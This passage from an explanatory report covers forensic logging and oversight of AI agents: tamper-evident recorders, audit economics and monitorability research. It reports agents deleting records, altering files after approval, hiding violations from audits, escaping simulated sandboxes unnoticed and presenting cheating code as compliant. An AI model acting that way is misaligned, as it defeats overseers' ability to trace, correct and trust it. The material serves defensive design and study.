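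Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds, compared with 20.3 for a plain log. An event took up 512 bytes instead of 272. Roughly one event in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to seal a batch. Most of the test data was artificial, and the only real agent runs contained 38 events in total.

The structured entries also made searching easier. In a planted incident, the researchers looked for the safety check on a destructive command. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them right, while a search of the structured log returned just the right one. The researchers wrote the incident and the queries themselves, so an investigator with a real case and a good commercial logging tool would probably see a smaller difference.

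A gateway records only what passes through it. In the example, it would record the order to run a script, but not each command inside the script. The recorder has the script's text because the agent wrote it through an earlier tool call, but a script can also download more code or leave a program that runs hours later. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore don't promise a complete record. They suggest attesting the gateway in future. Attestation would show that the gateway had started with the approved software, but not that the agent had no way around it. A company can close one important route around the gateway by keeping its cloud keys there instead of on the build server.

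### Whose action was it?

If three agents and a nightly maintenance job all use the key on the build server, the cloud provider's log would show that the key was used to delete the database at 14:07:12, but not which of the four used it. If each has its own key, the log identifies which one did it. Administrators who share a password create the same problem, but it is easier to solve for software because nobody has to remember the extra passwords.

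Investigators need to know not only which agent acted, but also who gave it the task and who gave it root. Nickolas Sharp could be connected to his actions through his home internet connection and PayPal account, but an agent has neither. Surapani and colleagues therefore want every important action to be traceable to a human being and to what that person actually delegated.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording human decisions in the same log as technical events. The researchers' open-source prototype lets staff enter approvals, exceptions to rules and formal statements, with the name of the person responsible and the reason. For the build server, such a log could show who approved root access and whether the approval covered production databases. The researchers warn that the log establishes the order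 of events but not that one caused another.

Approvals need to identify exactly what the person approved. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tests a system that divides the work among a planner, a gate that applies rules, an executor and an auditor. In an early version, an agent could get a file approved and then change it before it ran. Two of seven such attacks deleted a decoy file. All seven failed after Jing tied each approval to a hash of the file and made each approval valid only once.

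Just telling a model to ask first didn't work well. Three models that Jing gave this instruction let through 78.1% of dangerous operations. That figure includes operations for which the model asked for approval, because an agent running alone might approve its own request. On a larger set of cases, attempts to get around the rules succeeded 98.3% of the time with no controls, 30.8% with every control except the operating system's sandbox, and 7.7% with the full system. The full system also blocked 6 of 54 harmless tasks.

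Dividing roles gives less protection if one agent can approve another's requests. Jing quotes an industry analysis according to which agents can approve their own requests by routing them through each other, which a human can't do. The recorder's administrators should therefore be people, or at least agents that don't share credentials with the ones they record.

### Storing the entries

Agents often work in parallel, and this can damage a log without any tampering. When two programs wrote to Jing's log at once, it lost 9.66% of the entries, and with eight it lost 31.32%. The software that read the log also skipped damaged lines without warning. Making the programs take turns and wait for the disk stopped the losses, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. A company should test its own log with as many agents as it plans to use.

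The log also needs protection from later changes. A plain hash chain on the build server, like the one in the prototype by Ojewale and colleagues, is not enough. They suggest signatures or an outside timestamping service for more demanding uses.

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured what each layer of protection adds by editing and deleting events at ten positions in a log of 10,000. A hash chain alone revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed only those at the last event, because there was no later hash to check it against. When the events were also in Merkle trees, the verifier caught every edit and deletion. As with earlier tamper-evident logs, someone else still has to hold an earlier root, and entries made after a takeover may be false.

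### Does a blockchain add anything?

The Agent Flight Recorder can publish the root of each batch of events on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single operator can rewrite it. If a company shows two customers different versions of its log, at most one will match the published root. None of the simpler versions of the recorder in the test could detect this.

The cost depends heavily on the blockchain. The researchers estimate $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, with one root per 100 events, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. A recorder that handles one event a second would cost about $720 a year on the cheap network or $2.2 million a year on Ethereum. These estimates assume particular fees, which fluctuate.

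Independent witnesses can also detect two conflicting versions if the parties agree on the witnesses beforehand. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that the blockchain has an advantage in disputes between organisations that never made such an agreement. They recommend write-once storage and hash chains for a company's own investigations, and say that a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for two companies that can agree on one. They base these views on the properties of each method and did not test the alternatives.

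Even with a blockchain, someone has to publish in advance which account belongs to the recorder, or a dishonest operator could keep two accounts and choose between them later. The company also has to keep the entries themselves, because they can't be reconstructed from a root.

A blockchain would therefore add very little over witnesses in the case of the deleted database. It might be worthwhile if one company's agent had deleted another company's database and the companies had no common auditor.

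### Three investigations of the same deletion

In the simplest arrangement, the harness runs on the build server and keeps the transcript only there. The cloud provider's log shows when the deletion happened and that the shared key was used. An investigator may recover parts of the transcript from the disk, but a solid-state drive may already have erased them, and an agent with root could have edited them beforehand.

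Now suppose a forwarder sends new transcript entries to a separately administered collector every 30 seconds, most recently at 14:07:00. The collector has the developer's request, the settings file as the agent received it, and the text of the script. It doesn't have the command to run the script, because the script deleted the transcript before the forwarder sent the next batch.

| Question | Local transcript only | Forwarded every 30 seconds | Full design |
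|---|---|---|---|
| When did the deletion happen? | 14:07:12, from the provider's log | The same | The same |
| Who did it? | One of three agents or the nightly job | Probably the agent that wrote the script | The agent whose own key appears in the log |
| What had the developer asked for? | The developer's recollection | The recorded request | The recorded request |
| Who ordered the script to run? | Unknown | Missing entry | The agent, in a tool call stored before the script started |
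| What happened to the transcript? | It is missing | The script contained a command to delete its folder | The same, with proof that the agent ran this script |
| Did the agent do anything else? | Unknown | Unknown after 14:07:00 | Network and control-plane records show any other connections and requests |

The settings file might explain the accident. Suppose the version in the recorder labels the customer database as a test copy. That version came from the build server, so it may be false, but the investigator can compare it with the one in the company's code repository. If the repository version has the same label and a developer wrote that label months ago, the agent probably acted on a human mistake.

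Even with the full design, investigators can't be sure whether the agent meant to destroy its transcript. The script deleted a whole folder of old files without singling out the transcript, which suggests an accident. But an agent that wanted to hide something might choose that kind of command because it is inconspicuous.

### Comparing the records every day

A routine check would match each control-plane request in the provider's log with a tool call recorded by the gateway. If the log shows another deletion at 15:30 and the gateway recorded no tool call that could explain it, the agent may have left a program on the server. The check also shows whether the recorder works. A company that compares its records only after an accident may find that one of them stopped months ago.

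Whether anyone keeps doing this depends on the number of false alarms. If twenty agents each make 500 tool calls a day and one call in a thousand has no match for a harmless reason, staff have ten mismatches to examine each day. At five minutes each, that takes less than an hour. At one call in a hundred, it takes more than eight hours. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) similarly concludes that when regulators use AI to detect violations by companies and people have to review each flagged case, partial investment in AI monitoring can overload the reviewers instead of deterring violations.

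Even an excellent record of an agent's actions doesn't stop the agent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, restricted internet access and introduced real-time monitoring after its own test agents acted against real people, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In the example, requiring a second person's approval for production databases would have helped more than any log.

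### When more audits lead to better hiding

Companies can't examine every transcript closely, so they may audit a random sample. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, US National Bureau of Economic Research, October 2026) extends the economics of law enforcement to analyse what happens if agents know about the audits and can hide their violations.

In a simplified version of the model, an agent gains *g* from a violation and can spend *k* on hiding it. The company audits a fraction *a* of actions. An audit finds a violation with probability *p*, which is lower if the agent has hidden it. If the audit finds the violation, the agent loses *S*. The agent violates the rules if *g* − *k* − *apS* is positive, either with some way of hiding the violation or without hiding it (*k* = 0).

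Suppose the penalty for a detected violation is 10, and the effort of hiding one is equivalent to a penalty of 2. An audit always finds an open violation but finds a hidden one only 20% of the time.

| Actions audited | Agent that would gain 2.5 | Agent that would gain 4 | Chance of catching a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Violates openly | Violates openly | 20% |
| 50% | Follows the rules | Violates and hides it | 10% |

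More audits deter the agent with less to gain. The other agent now finds it worthwhile to hide, so the company catches half as large a share of the remaining violations despite auditing two and a half times as much. If the company counted only the violations its audits found, it might conclude that the problem had nearly disappeared.

Raising the penalty to 100 would deter both agents if slightly more than 10% of actions were audited. Gans and Holden point out that the company that trains an AI model can choose such penalties freely, whereas a human employee can lose only a limited amount. But if hiding destroys the evidence completely, *p* is zero and the second agent gains 4 − 2 = 2, regardless of the penalty or how often actions are audited.

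Audits also fail if the agent can find out in advance which actions the company will audit. Suppose the agent loses 1 by finding out and gains 4 from a violation. It can then break the rules only when the company won't audit, and it comes out ahead unless the company audits at least 75% of actions. A heavier penalty makes no difference, because the agent never incurs it.

Rare audits can therefore deter every agent only under three conditions: the evidence survives attempts to hide it, agents can't learn beforehand what will be audited, and penalties can exceed the loss of the task's reward. Gans and Holden conclude that in the Hugging Face case, the evidence of the main violation survived, but the other two conditions were not met. An agent earned nothing if it stopped, and could lose only the credit for the task if it was caught.

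The recommended design mainly helps with the first condition, by keeping the evidence out of the agent's reach, but it can also help with the second. *Blindfold* (2026) found that in the agent software it examined, agents could freely learn whether an audit was coming. If the recorder stores everything, the company can choose which transcripts to review after the agent has finished, so the agent cannot learn the choice while it is working.

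*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which presents a separate mathematical model of the same incident, implies that an agent gains more by tampering with records when the check of those records is more credible. This is another reason to store the records where agents can't tamper with them. The paper also discusses false credentials that trigger an alarm when anyone uses them. Agents may be more cautious if they know such traps may exist.

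These models assume that agents weigh gains against penalties, and Gans and Holden acknowledge that a nominal penalty may not change what an agent prefers. A company that rents an AI model also can't set the penalties used in its training. In an experiment with 20 small coding tasks, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found that a threat of review deterred one AI model from cheating, whereas a sentence stating the rule stopped all the tested models from cheating. The tasks were far simpler than running a build server, but stating the rule takes almost no effort, so a company should do that before relying on audits.

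### Reasoning that never reaches the transcript

Investigators of human intruders seldom have a record of what the person was thinking. An agent's transcript may contain visible reasoning, which in the Hugging Face case revealed a motive that the actions alone could not. But visible reasoning is an incomplete record of why an agent acted, and it may become less complete.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

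The Chinese news article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning could decide to delete a database without mentioning the decision in the transcript. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, although this was still difficult over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave content out without being told to.

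Actions are becoming harder to interpret too. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. An investigator has an easier task than such a monitor, because they already know something went wrong and have time to compare several records.

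Agents that break a rule usually mention the rule in their stated reasoning. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) examined 6,743 cases in which agents recommended a supplier that lacked a required certificate. The agents mentioned the rule in 96% of them. In the other 4%, they wrote only about factors such as cost or quality, so someone reading the transcript would not learn that they had ignored a rule. Models that broke the rule less often were not always more open about it. Mistral Small had the second-best compliance record but the highest share of violations in which it didn't mention the rule, 7.4%.

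An agent's report to its user deserves even less trust. In the coding experiment, only 30% of the agents' explanations for cheating clearly described the conflict with the specification. More than a fifth presented code that broke the specification as compliant. The researchers could tell because they had kept a record of all actions outside the container.

The Agent Flight Recorder leaves out visible reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that the form of this reasoning varies between models, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a model's provider may forbid customers to log it. These are good reasons to store it separately under stricter access rules, but not to discard it.

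### Running the agent again

A researcher with a ReVirt log could replay a break-in exactly, but an investigator who gives an agent the same task again may see something different. Jing presented the same cases to three models five times each, using the setting meant to make their answers most consistent. All five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model.

The recorder therefore has to store the model's actual outputs. An investigator can then replay the example by feeding those outputs to the harness on a copy of the build server from before the accident. The replay shows what the commands did, but not why the model chose them. Asking the model again a hundred times could show how often it makes the same choice, if the company recorded the exact version, instructions and settings, and the provider still offers that version.

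### Private data in transcripts

A transcript can contain anything the agent read, including customers' records, employees' messages and passwords. A central store of all transcripts is therefore a target for intruders. Pirch and colleagues recommend recording selectively and controlling who can read the logs. If the recorder replaces each password with a label, investigators can still tell which password the agent used.

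Bindschaedler and colleagues keep only hashes and basic details in the main log and encrypt the full contents elsewhere, with a different key for each event. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand gets three keys and can't read the rest. But the recorder derives these keys from a single key for each batch, so anyone who obtains that key can read the whole batch. To erase an event for good, the company has to destroy the event's key and also destroy or replace the batch key, because it could otherwise compute the event's key again.

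### Legal duties and guidance

The European Union's AI Act contains the most specific logging duties. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use the systems. Other laws, particularly on data protection, may set a different period.

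High-risk systems include those used for recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, so a coding agent on a build server would usually not count as one. The Act's rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until, at the latest, December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An organisation should check the current text for the date that applies to its system.

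A company could meet the EU AI Act's logging requirements and still lose the evidence. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering. The minimum retention period of six months is also less than half the average time that BRICKSTORM intruders went undetected.

Jing points out that in the United States, NIST's general catalogue of security controls already covers separation of duties and the protection of audit records from unauthorised changes and deletion. In 2026 NIST also started an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre began examining how agents should be identified, authenticated and authorised. This work is preparatory and doesn't bind companies. Singapore's government has published a framework for AI agents that recommends extending identity management to them, so that organisations can track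 each agent's behaviour and establish who is accountable for it.

Companies that rent agents from a supplier may not control the recorder. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report by the research institute Data & Society, advises them to require access to records relevant to an incident, independent review and clear procedures for reporting failures. The best time to negotiate these terms is before signing the contract, because the supplier may have reasons to withhold its records after an accident.
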